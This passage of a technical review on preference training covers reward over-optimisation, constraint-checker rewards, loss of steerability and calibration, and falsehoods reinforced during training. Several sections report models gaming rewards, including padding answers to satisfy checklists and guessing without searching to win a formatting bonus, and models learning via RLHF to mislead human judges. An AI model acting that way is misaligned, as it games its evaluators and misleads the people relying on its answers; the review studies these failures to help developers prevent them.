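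Chang and colleagues' penalty applied only to answers with a positive score. This threshold is arbitrary because a Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change which long answers were penalised. Correcting for length also does not prevent over-optimisation in general. In the experiments with DPO-like methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but performance still declined, and the correction may have made the decline worse. In those experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

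### Better reward models and ensembles

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed the harm, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The returns from more data of the same kind diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%.

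A more direct approach is to train the reward model on examples about constraints. *GAPO* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes good answers and alters their prompts so that the answers no longer comply. In the leaf example, this would mean keeping the 85-word answer and changing the limit to 50 words. Because the answer is the same for both prompts, the reward model can't rely on its general appeal and has to tell the prompts apart. The reward model keeps training alongside the policy and also learns to reject the policy's own answers.

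On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.8 before training, 75.6 after PPO with a fixed reward model of this kind, and 83.9 after GAPO. SFT on good answers reached 78.3, so training with a learned reward beat imitation only when the reward model kept training too. The test was also easy, because the training prompts came from IFEval itself, which left only 108 for testing. Length limits remained difficult. The model met 42.3% of them before training, 50.0% after PPO and 57.7% after GAPO, percentages that correspond to 11, 13 and 15 out of 26.

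DPO on the same data lowered the score to 33.3, but this is weak evidence about how ordinary DPO would perform. The Z(x) term cancels from DPO's loss only when both answers are to the same prompt, and here the prompts differed.

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If three models give candidate A scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and candidate B scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, B has the higher average but A has the higher minimum. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum helps enforce a constraint as long as at least one model gives a low score to the answer that violates it.

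Yao and colleagues used agreement of this sort to select training data. Three copies of Qwen3-8B rated answers for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth lowered the ratings of answers with flaws. Yao and colleagues kept 1,871 of 54,236 answers, and the three raters agreed on whether nearly all of these were good or bad. They then trained Mistral on the selected answers with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Mistral's IFEval score rose from 52.7 to 57.3, compared with 52.8 for the same number of random answers and 53.2 for answers chosen by helpfulness alone. Agreement evidently helped, but none of the raters specifically checked constraints, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems.

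Developers can also retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula predicts that this helps if every new reward model is as good as the last. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can go wrong because the policy generates the answers the reward model learns from. A policy that exploits an error produces data concentrated around that error, and retraining on this data can reinforce the error. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, as would be the case for a reward model that cannot count words. They propose penalising the policy for its influence on the next reward model, and report that this prevented the problem in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

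### The order of training stages

ByteDance and Amazon both train on their most reliable rewards first. Chang and colleagues do this so that the model spends less time training on a reward it can exploit. They add that this order does not protect earlier gains, since every later stage changes the same weights, and that they never showed it to be the best order.

Shen and colleagues tested part of this idea on the 150-billion-parameter model by comparing prompt selection alone with prompt selection plus the early emphasis on coding and mathematics. The early emphasis raised the STEM and coding scores by more than a point each. It raised instruction following only from 35.9 to 36.4 and the overall score from 35.1 to 35.4. Shen and colleagues did not mark either of these two smaller gains as statistically significant.

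### Rewards from a constraint checker, and how models game them

A program can check a word limit without error, so a verifiable reward would give candidate A 1 point and candidate B none, however good B's extra material is. Chang and colleagues built a training stage on this principle. A second language model attached between two and six constraints to each of 14,000 prompts and wrote a Python function to check each constraint. Another 13,000 prompts were conversations, averaging six turns, in which the model had to remember earlier instructions. A language model judged the instructions that no program could check. An answer earned the reward only if it met every condition.

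GRPO compares 16 answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the policy learns nothing, so Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that the policy already passed more than 80% of the time. They also dropped prompts on which the second model failed four times in a row. This removes impossible constraints, but it can't detect a checker that passes answers it should reject.

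| Checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| After reasoning and coding stages | 90.5 | 63.8 |
| After constraint stage | 94.5 | 77.8 |
| Finished model | 95.4 | 76.9 |

The 14-point gain on IFBench is good evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy familiar constraints, because IFBench's constraints differ from IFEval's. The score on Multi-Challenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 31.1 to 55.8 in the same stage. Scores in science and mathematics changed little.

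A checker misses any flaw it doesn't test for. The answer "Leaves get old" meets a 100-word limit, as does a false explanation. A checker that counts words by splitting text at spaces would treat a long chain of hyphenated words as one word. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, Tülu 3 got better at following constraints, but the general quality of its responses fell.

Chang and colleagues found two more forms of gaming. When they added desirable but non-essential conditions, giving about ten conditions per prompt, the model began to write long, redundant answers that tried to cover as many as possible. With only the essential conditions, its average response instead shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. A checklist can therefore create a length bias much like that of a learned reward model. Later, when training the model to search the web, they gave a small bonus for putting the final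 answer in a box. The model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching, so they removed the bonus.

Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a learned preference reward to the checker's reward, which requires choosing how to weight the two. In the leaf example, a checker reward of 1 point is enough to overcome B's lead of 0.8, but it would not overcome a lead of 1.5. Giving the preference reward only to answers that pass the check avoids this problem, but the model then gets no credit for nearly complying.

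Chang and colleagues instead used the two kinds of reward in sequence, training on constraints first and the learned reward last. Before the learned-reward stage, their model won 38.6% of its creative-writing comparisons, while the original developer's trained version of the same base model won 60.3%. The learned-reward stage raised their model's win rate to 53.0%. They did not publish creative-writing scores from before the constraint stage, so it is unclear whether constraint training caused the deficit.

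## Steering a model towards views its training did not favour

Many instructions are harder to check than a word count, such as a request to reply in one customer's style or to argue for a policy the model would not recommend. To follow them, a model needs in-context steerability, the ability to let the prompt override its usual answer. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectrum Tuning* that finished models are often worse at this than the pretrained models they came from.

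### Examples that inform and examples that override

Sorensen and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each developer produced its instruction-tuned version with its own mixture of training stages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a learned reward model from the effects of SFT or DPO.

Examples in a prompt can show a model what the task is, or they can give it new information. If a prompt shows three film reviews labelled positive or negative and then an unlabelled one, the examples only clarify the task, and most readers would give the last review the same label. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation. If the prompt instead shows how one person answered five survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's sixth answer, the examples contain new information. Only this second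 kind of task tests steerability, because the most common answer in the population may be wrong for this person, and the model then has to let the examples override the answer it would otherwise give.

For these tests, Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks involve predicting one person's opinions or ratings, while others use random draws of numbers or collections of similar texts. They tried three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned model and kept the best result. The table shows counts of the changes in accuracy from the pretrained to the instruction-tuned model. The published counts add up to one fewer than the stated totals.

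| Type of task | Comparisons | Lower | No significant change | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Existing ability | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Two of the seven gains in steering came from predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what developers train these models for.

Accuracy understates the change because it only measures whether the model's top answer was right. In a task based on individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning. But its loss, the average of −log p for the answer the person gave, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability of that answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. When the tuned model's top answer was wrong, it tended to give the person's actual answer hardly any probability.

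Loss on free text also rose in 117 of 144 comparisons and fell in only two. This evidence is weaker, because the loss depends on the exact words people wrote. A model with a strong style of its own would have a high loss even if it captured the person's view.

### Playing a member of a group or describing the group

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can answer as members of a group would, and how well they can estimate the group's views. It used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. In the first test, a model answered many times as an interviewee, sometimes with a stated political leaning, income or religion. In the second, it directly stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average error, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match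 the real survey.

| Model pair | As interviewees: base | As interviewees: post-trained | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made every model worse at playing interviewees, but it made two of the three better at stating percentages, so the knowledge had evidently survived. Although the base models played interviewees better than the post-trained ones, their error was about the same as the 0.271 that results from assuming every option is equally popular. They did better at preserving the differences between groups, which they shrank to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

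This distinction helps explain why larger studies can seem to favour post-training. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers and found that instruction-tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters beat their base versions overall. But it had the instruction-tuned models state percentages and read the base models' answers from token probabilities. Even so, instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt on questions that divided them.

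### Training on whole distributions

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT and uses no reward. It normally starts from the pretrained model. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists examples of it in random order. The loss is computed only on the outputs, such as a person's answers to survey questions.

The model predicts the first answer from the description alone. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model assigns yes a probability of exactly 70%. Assigning it 99% would raise the average loss to 1.39. The loss therefore penalises the overconfidence seen in the World Values Survey task. For later answers, the model can lower its loss further by using the person's earlier answers. Training makes only one pass over the 38,800 sequences, because repeated passes could teach the model individual answers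 instead of their distribution.

The test tasks came from data sources that the training had not used. The table gives averages over the three model families.

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice steering loss (Spectrum-tuned = 1) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Distance from real answer distributions | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid outputs in 100, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
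| Different valid outputs in 100, with three examples too | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Most of Spectrum Tuning's gain over the instruction-tuned models came from recovering abilities the pretrained models already had. In 15 comparisons with the pretrained models, it raised steering accuracy in three, lowered it in two and made no significant difference in ten. The largest new benefit appears when the prompt contains no examples, a setting in which pretrained models rarely produce a valid output and instruction-tuned models tend to repeat themselves.

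Spectrum-tuned models were less useful for ordinary tasks than instruction-tuned ones. They usually scored lower on general benchmarks, where they performed about as well as pretrained models, and they often missed explicit requirements such as "In five words".

In another experiment, Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to the instruction-tuned models instead of the pretrained ones. The steering loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, and the distance from real distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069. These models could therefore still be made steerable after post-training. The ability may have survived post-training, or the tens of thousands of relevant sequences may have taught it again.

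### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained their own models so that they could vary the training pressure and measure how it affected steerability. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two defensible answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference that the psychologist Geert Hofstede described, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them.

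For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each end, which they call a pole, making twelve runs for every method and setting. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family.

They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They also used RLHF on Llama 3.1, with reward models trained separately for each pole. All the training used multiple-choice questions.

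Each model then received three kinds of prompt. The default prompt gave the question without mentioning a view. The steering prompt described one pole as a principle and told the model to follow it even against its own preference. The recognition prompt asked only which of the two answers matched the principle. A question counted as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model chose correctly for both poles, so a model that always picked the same pole would score zero.

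The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with SFT. The last column shows a later repair.

| Held-out questions | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row "default collapse". A developer may want a firm default, but the loss in the second row is harder to defend because the user has explicitly asked for the other view. Steerability fell to 27% within the first 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The models also chose the trained pole by default on 99% of questions about work and family, so they had learned a general preference rather than answers to particular questions.

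The damage was much milder when the models answered in their own words. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. The default score moved from 4.00 to 6.09, towards the trained pole, even though the models had never trained on free text. When the prompt asked for the opposite pole, the score for following the instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.94 after 48 updates and to 4.89 after 1,314. By then the models picked the trained answer on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the prompt asked for, but their free-text answers still leaned slightly towards the requested view.

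### What the KL penalty preserved

Dierking and colleagues also varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their β is the inverse of the penalty's weight. The values below are converted so that a larger β means a stronger penalty.

With DPO, which uses no separate reward model, the model's default view became almost entirely one-sided at every penalty strength β. Steerability depended much more on β. Steerability and recognition both stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still adopt the other view when asked.

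With RLHF, a weaker penalty moved the default further. The final models chose the trained pole 52% of the time at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02. The formula for the optimal policy predicts a steep change in this range. If the trained pole's answer scores 0.3 points higher, a typical lead for these reward models, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by exp(0.3/β), which is about 4.5 at β = 0.2 and more than three million at β = 0.02.

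Multiple-choice steerability and recognition fell during training at every β, and faster when the penalty was weaker. In free text, however, the penalty didn't protect steerability. After 48 updates, the average score for following both kinds of instruction was about 6 at every β, but by the end of training it had fallen to 4.31 with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) and to 5.38 with the weaker one (β = 0.001).

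The way Dierking and colleagues computed the penalty may explain this. They rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one, then compared only those rescaled values between the starting and trained models. If the starting model gives the answers 60% and 30%, and the trained model gives them 6% and 3%, the penalty is zero, although the trained model now writes something else 91% of the time. Similar drift occurred at β = 0.1, where the final models gave the two answer sentences a combined probability of only 19%. The usual penalty covers everything the policy writes and would have counted this drift, so these runs provide little evidence of how well the usual penalty protects steerability in free text.

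### "Can't" or "won't"

When steering fails, the model may be unable to tell which answer fits the requested view, or it may be able to tell but still choose the answer its training favoured. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. They are distinguished using the recognition prompt, which has the same question, answers and principle as the steering prompt but a different task.

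When steering failed, recognition usually failed too. For Llama after SFT, the table's percentages imply that this happened in about nine out of ten failures. Refusal to follow the instruction could explain only the remaining failures.

But "can't" is probably too strong. The models wrote prose that leaned towards the requested view, which they would not have done if they couldn't tell the two views apart. They may have failed the recognition test because SFT had taught them to pick one pole's answer whenever a prompt listed two, as the recognition prompt does. To help settle this, a recognition test could ask the model to explain in free text how a person with the stated view would decide.

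Recognition and steering are also less closely linked than they appear in the final SFT results. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised both poles on only 76%. So on at least 12% of questions, it could follow both instructions without passing the recognition test.

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with Pew survey questions, using the majority opinions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles. SFT towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%.

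### Training on recognition questions

Dierking and colleagues next trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, above its original level, and the models still chose the trained pole by default on 90% of questions. In free text, they scored 6.63 for following instructions, slightly above the untrained model's 6.28. On the political survey questions, steerability rose from 31% to 66%, and the default hardly changed.

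This fits the view that SFT had suppressed the ability without erasing it. But the recognition and steering prompts had nearly the same wording, so some of the gain may come from transfer between two similar tasks, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge.

The repair also had side effects. The model trained to favour short-term outcomes kept that default on only 35% of questions. On average, 13% of free-text answers were unusable, rising to 79% for the model trained to value cooperation over competition. The free-text scores exclude these answers.

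### From one-sided experiments to chat models

Dierking and colleagues deliberately pushed models towards one side of a single value to isolate the cause. Real post-training rarely does this, so the size of the losses they measured is a poor guide to current chat models. Training only on multiple-choice questions probably added to the loss on multiple-choice tests, since the loss was milder in free text. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

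However, models also defaulted to the trained pole when the labels were mixed. When a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other pole, a model trained by RLHF at β = 0.001 still defaulted to the trained pole on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. When 45% of the labels favoured the other pole, it did so on 70% of questions.

The RLHF experiments need the most caution. They used one model family and allowed only two answers, so Dierking and colleagues could compute the gradients exactly instead of sampling answers from the policy. The policy therefore could not exploit the reward model with strange outputs. The reward models trained on unanimous labels also ranked nearly all the answer pairs as intended. The multiple-choice scores compare the letters A and B, but in most RLHF settings the models gave the two letters a combined probability of less than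 40%. The SFT result is more secure on this point, because steerability was still no higher than 0.9% in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability.

SFT removed nearly all multiple-choice steerability without any reward, so the effect does not require a learned reward model. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), an older paper on SFT, is consistent with this. It reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on context in the prompt, and suggests that models learn from such data to give the user's text less weight. Marking the examples that did depend on context improved performance on tasks that require it.

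Sorensen and colleagues tested more realistic models but, unlike the researchers in the other experiments, didn't control the training. Together, the two sets of experiments make it likely that post-training can reduce steerability, but they don't show how much of the loss in a released model comes from RLHF.

### Setting the mix of views in advance

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. Dierking and colleagues' other proposal, stance-distribution matching (SDM), changes the default itself. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training maximises

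E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the policy's answers that express each view, q is the target share, and λ is the weight on matching the target. Khalifa and colleagues' distribution matching also lets a developer set target shares, but SDM combines these targets with a separate reward.

If there are two views, A and B, and every answer for A scores Δ points more than every answer for B, the optimal odds of A against B are

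(odds under π₀)^(β/(β+λ)) · (odds under q)^(λ/(β+λ)) · exp(Δ/(β+λ))

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary RLHF optimum. As λ grows, the odds approach the target. Suppose 60% of the starting model's answers favour a detailed travel plan, the target is 50%, and answers favouring detailed plans score 0.3 points higher. The table gives the share of these answers after training.

| Penalty for leaving the starting model | λ = 0 (RLHF) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
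|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 96.8% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| β = 0.01 | almost 100% | 94.1% | 57.5% |

With λ = 1, making β ten times smaller hardly changes the balance. The share stays above 50% because detailed plans still earn more reward. Within each view, SDM keeps the proportions that RLHF would have produced, so training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones.

A language model labels whether a question involves the chosen dimension and places each sampled answer on the seven-point scale. The training program keeps a running count of recent answers at each position and adds λ × log(target share / recent share) to the reward. With λ = 1, if a position should make up 25% of answers but has recently made up only 5%, the reward for an answer that takes it rises by about 1.6. If the target is 10% and the recent share is 30%, the reward falls by about 1.1.

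Dierking and colleagues tested SDM in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Unlike their main RLHF experiments, these runs sampled free-text answers and used PPO-style updates, with β = 0.01 and λ = 1. A learned reward model favoured one pole of one dimension, while SDM set a target for another.

In the first run, the probability of the rewarded pole, competitive achievement, rose from 43% to 97%. Answers about hierarchy moved closer to a target with views at both ends, with KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the probability of the rewarded pole, enjoyment over restraint, rose from 82% to 91%. For answers about individual choice versus group loyalty, the divergence from the target fell only from 1.12 to 0.67. Many of those questions also involved enjoyment, so the reward conflicted with the target.

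These results are preliminary, and the same judge model scored the answers in training and in the final test. SDM also matches the target across all relevant questions combined rather than on each one. A policy could reach an even split by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, so a user who repeated a question would never see the other side. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether the SDM models followed steering prompts, so for now the method is a remedy only for default collapse.

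## Factual knowledge and memorised text after preference training

Steering tests measure whether a model can depart from its usual answer. Factual questions have one correct answer, so they test more directly whether preference training removes knowledge. Training could also lead a model to make new false claims, or leave it able to repeat passages of training data word for word.

### GPT-4: equal exam scores, worse calibration

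OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the pretrained GPT-4 with the version trained by RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of several exams. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so RLHF apparently removed none of the knowledge these exams test. In the InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA experiments, multiple-choice scores fell less than scores for written answers. OpenAI disclosed few details of GPT-4's training, so outsiders cannot tell what prevented a loss.

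Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, did get worse. OpenAI measured it for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, using the probability the model gave to each option as its confidence. To compute the usual summary, the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps. GPT-4's error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after preference training.

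RLHF could do this without changing accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two plausible options. It gives its preferred option a probability of 60% every time and is right on 60 questions, so it is perfectly calibrated. Then suppose the reward model scores the preferred option 0.5 points higher than the other. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that option's odds by exp(5), or about 148, which raises its probability to 99.6%. The model still picks the same options and gets 60 right, but its confidence is almost 40 points too high.

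This sharpening is a likely cause of GPT-4's worse calibration, but OpenAI's comparison can't confirm it because it covers only the pretrained and finished models, and SFT may have contributed. Sorensen and colleagues found similar overconfidence on survey questions.

### TruthfulQA scores after each stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B after each stage of training. All four were small and already old at the time. The researchers first did SFT on the preferred answers from about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They then trained each SFT model in two separate ways, using PPO with a learned reward model of 6 billion parameters and DPO without one.

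The truthfulness test was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model picks the one true answer out of four or five. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods. SFT caused most of the fall, so a learned reward model can't be the main cause.

The 25% decline is probably relative, so a drop from 40% to 30% would count as 25%. Li and colleagues appear to calculate their other averages this way. On a test of moral judgement, the models' error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO, which they report as an average improvement of 31%. They write in the caption to the truthfulness results that accuracy "slightly decreases".

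In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, by contrast, PPO raised the share of true and informative answers on the same questions. But OpenAI let the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a fixed list, so a model could do well by giving a cautious reply that no such list contains. The training data also differed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a language model wrote the answers used for SFT, and labellers only marked which of each pair was better. The better of two answers can still be false or evasive. When one user asked for the best-selling candy in the US, the preferred reply was that there is a lot of candy.

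Part of the fall could also come from how the models answered. The prompt told them to repeat the correct option, and the smallest untrained model failed to repeat any option on 8.2% of questions. Li and colleagues do not report this figure for the trained models. In one of their sample answers, the model wrote the number of the correct option followed by the words of a wrong one, which may or may not count as knowing the fact, depending on the scoring rule.

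### Scores too low for forgetting to explain

Some variants of DPO seem to cause much larger losses. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of commonsense questions. They then trained it to follow instructions, using SFT followed by DPO or a related method, and tested it on the same questions again. None of the methods used a learned reward model. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the commonsense questions and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

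| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | BoolQ | HellaSwag | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After commonsense training | 3.4 | 74.2 | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 73.0 | 93.9 | 83.8 |
| SimPO | 12.7 | 33.6 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| R-DPO | 11.4 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| KTO | 8.0 | 44.5 | 93.4 | 76.2 |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4 | 74.4 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 74.7 | 94.2 | 85.4 |

Ordinary DPO lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. SimPO, which drops the reference model, and R-DPO, which adds a penalty for length, each lowered them by more than 14 points. Yang and colleagues use these tests to assess how much knowledge a model has forgotten, but forgetting alone shouldn't produce a score as low as R-DPO's 25.3% on BoolQ. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would get about half of them right.

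A change in answer format is the more likely explanation, for example if the model writes a paragraph where the scoring program expects "yes" or "no". Reading the answers to see how many contain a usable choice would be an easy way to check this. BoolQ and HellaSwag together account for about 60% of SimPO's total loss and 70% of R-DPO's. The smaller losses on the other six tests, mostly between 2 and 10 points for these two methods, may still include some forgotten knowledge.

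Yang and colleagues' method, RoPO, limits how the weights can change. It treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. Training can change the lengths, but it has to rotate all the arrows together, so the angles between them stay fixed. If two arrows point at 0° and 30°, training can turn them to 20° and 50° but must keep them 30° apart. The idea is that some of a model's knowledge lies in these angles. RoPO trains 0.015% as many parameters as full training.

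RoPO preserved the old abilities slightly better than DPO and won more often on AlpacaEval 2. The evidence that the angles matter is weaker, because DPO with LoRA kept the average at 85.0% without holding them fixed. Training few parameters may be enough to protect these abilities when the new training is mild, but it did not protect instruction-following in Sun and colleagues' safety experiments.

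Yang and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics with DPO and tested it on science questions from ARC. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 57.2%, but only to 58.7% with RoPO. DPO losses of about this size are more typical of their results than the large ones on BoolQ.

### Why a preference reward can favour invention

A model can keep all its factual knowledge after preference training and still state more falsehoods, because labellers often can't check what they read. Suppose someone asks for a biography of a little-known chemist. One answer gives her field and year of birth and says the rest is uncertain. Another adds an invented birthplace, doctoral supervisor and prize. The second looks more informative, and checking it would take much longer than reading it, so a labeller may prefer it.

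Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each extra detail raises an answer's score by 0.3 points and that a falsehood lowers it by 2 points if the labeller notices it. If labellers notice one falsehood in 20, an invented detail gains 0.3 points and loses 0.1 on average. Inventing details raises the average score as long as labellers notice fewer than 15% of falsehoods. A reward model trained on their choices learns roughly this average, and the policy then learns to include details whether or not it has reliable ones. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because a plausible detail, such as a birthplace, is the kind of text the reference model already writes.

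*FLAME*, a 2024 paper by Sheng-Chieh Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues, attributes factual errors after standard alignment training to two causes. Preference rewards favour long answers, which give the model more chances to be wrong. SFT on human-written answers also contributes, because these contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Training on facts it can't recall may teach the model to make similar claims whether or not it knows them to be true.

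Confident argument can have the same effect as extra detail. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with PPO and then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made people approve of the answers more often but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming tasks. The time limit probably increased the effect, but labellers who produce preference data also work quickly.

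### Models that learn their own false claims

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that even a reward that checks answers exactly can reinforce false claims if it checks only the final answer. They use "memorise" to mean recalling a claim, not reproducing text word for word.

They trained six models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families with GRPO. Their notation refers to a "reward model", but the reward came from a program, not a network trained on preferences. For questions from TriviaQA, the program checked whether the model's final response contained an accepted answer. For QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, it compared the model's choice with the correct one. The stories and articles were not in the prompt, because the models had already learned them through further pretraining.

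Models trained to reason write out their reasoning before answering. Asked about the highest mountain, a model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then give the right answer. The program that scores the answer gives full reward, and training makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about Arizona. In responses that ended correctly, between 27% and 55% of sentences contained a false claim, depending on the model and the dataset.

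To measure what the models learned from this, Atmakuru and Goyal took one correct response to each training question and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false claim in it. For TriviaQA, a web search confirmed that the claim was false, and a manual check of 200 claims found that 98% were false. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one option. They compared how often the model picked that option just before the training step that rewarded the claim and at later checkpoints. In a further test, they replaced one of the other options with "None of the above".

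The table shows average changes, in percentage points, after the point at which the model produced the claim.

| Where the false claim came from | Picks the claim: QuALITY | Picks the claim: TriviaQA | Picks "None of the above": QuALITY | Picks "None of the above": TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to training questions | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Wrong responses to training questions | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |
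| Responses to held-out questions | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |

When choosing from a list, the models became more likely to pick claims from rewarded responses, but mostly not claims from wrong responses. This contrast is good evidence that the reward caused the change, since both kinds of claim appeared in the same training. The model's probability of writing the false claim in reply to the original question also rose sharply after the rewarded step. This matters because a model may pick a claim from a list but never write it when answering a question.

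The loss of abstention did not carry over to held-out questions. Across the six models and two datasets, the rate of choosing "None of the above" fell by 7.23 points for rewarded false claims but by only 0.07 points for claims about questions that were not in training. The rate rose in some models and fell in others. A developer who tests abstention only on new questions would therefore miss the problem.

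Claims from difficult questions left the strongest traces. Atmakuru and Goyal offer a possible explanation based on how GRPO weights responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6, and if seven are correct, each gets about 0.4. A false claim in the only correct response to a hard question therefore gets seven times the weight of one in a correct response to an easy question. This pattern is troubling for developers, who often choose hard questions because models learn the most about mathematics from them.

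On TriviaQA, models learned the false claims they later corrected about as strongly as the rest, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. The learned claims also persisted through another full pass over the training questions.

A KL penalty reduced the effect on QuALITY by only 0.52 points on average. Its weight was just 0.001, so the result doesn't show what a stronger penalty would do. PPO with the same reward gave similar results to GRPO. A learned reward model that reads only the final answer would presumably reinforce false claims in the same way, but Atmakuru and Goyal did not test one.

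These changes are modest, and the models improved overall. Over two passes, accuracy on new questions rose by 8.9 points for QuALITY and 3.2 for TriviaQA. But the added falsehoods could displace facts a model knew. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. On these, the models chose the true answer 27 times at first and 15 times after one pass, while they chose the false claim 8 times at first and 14 times after.

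### Copying training data word for word

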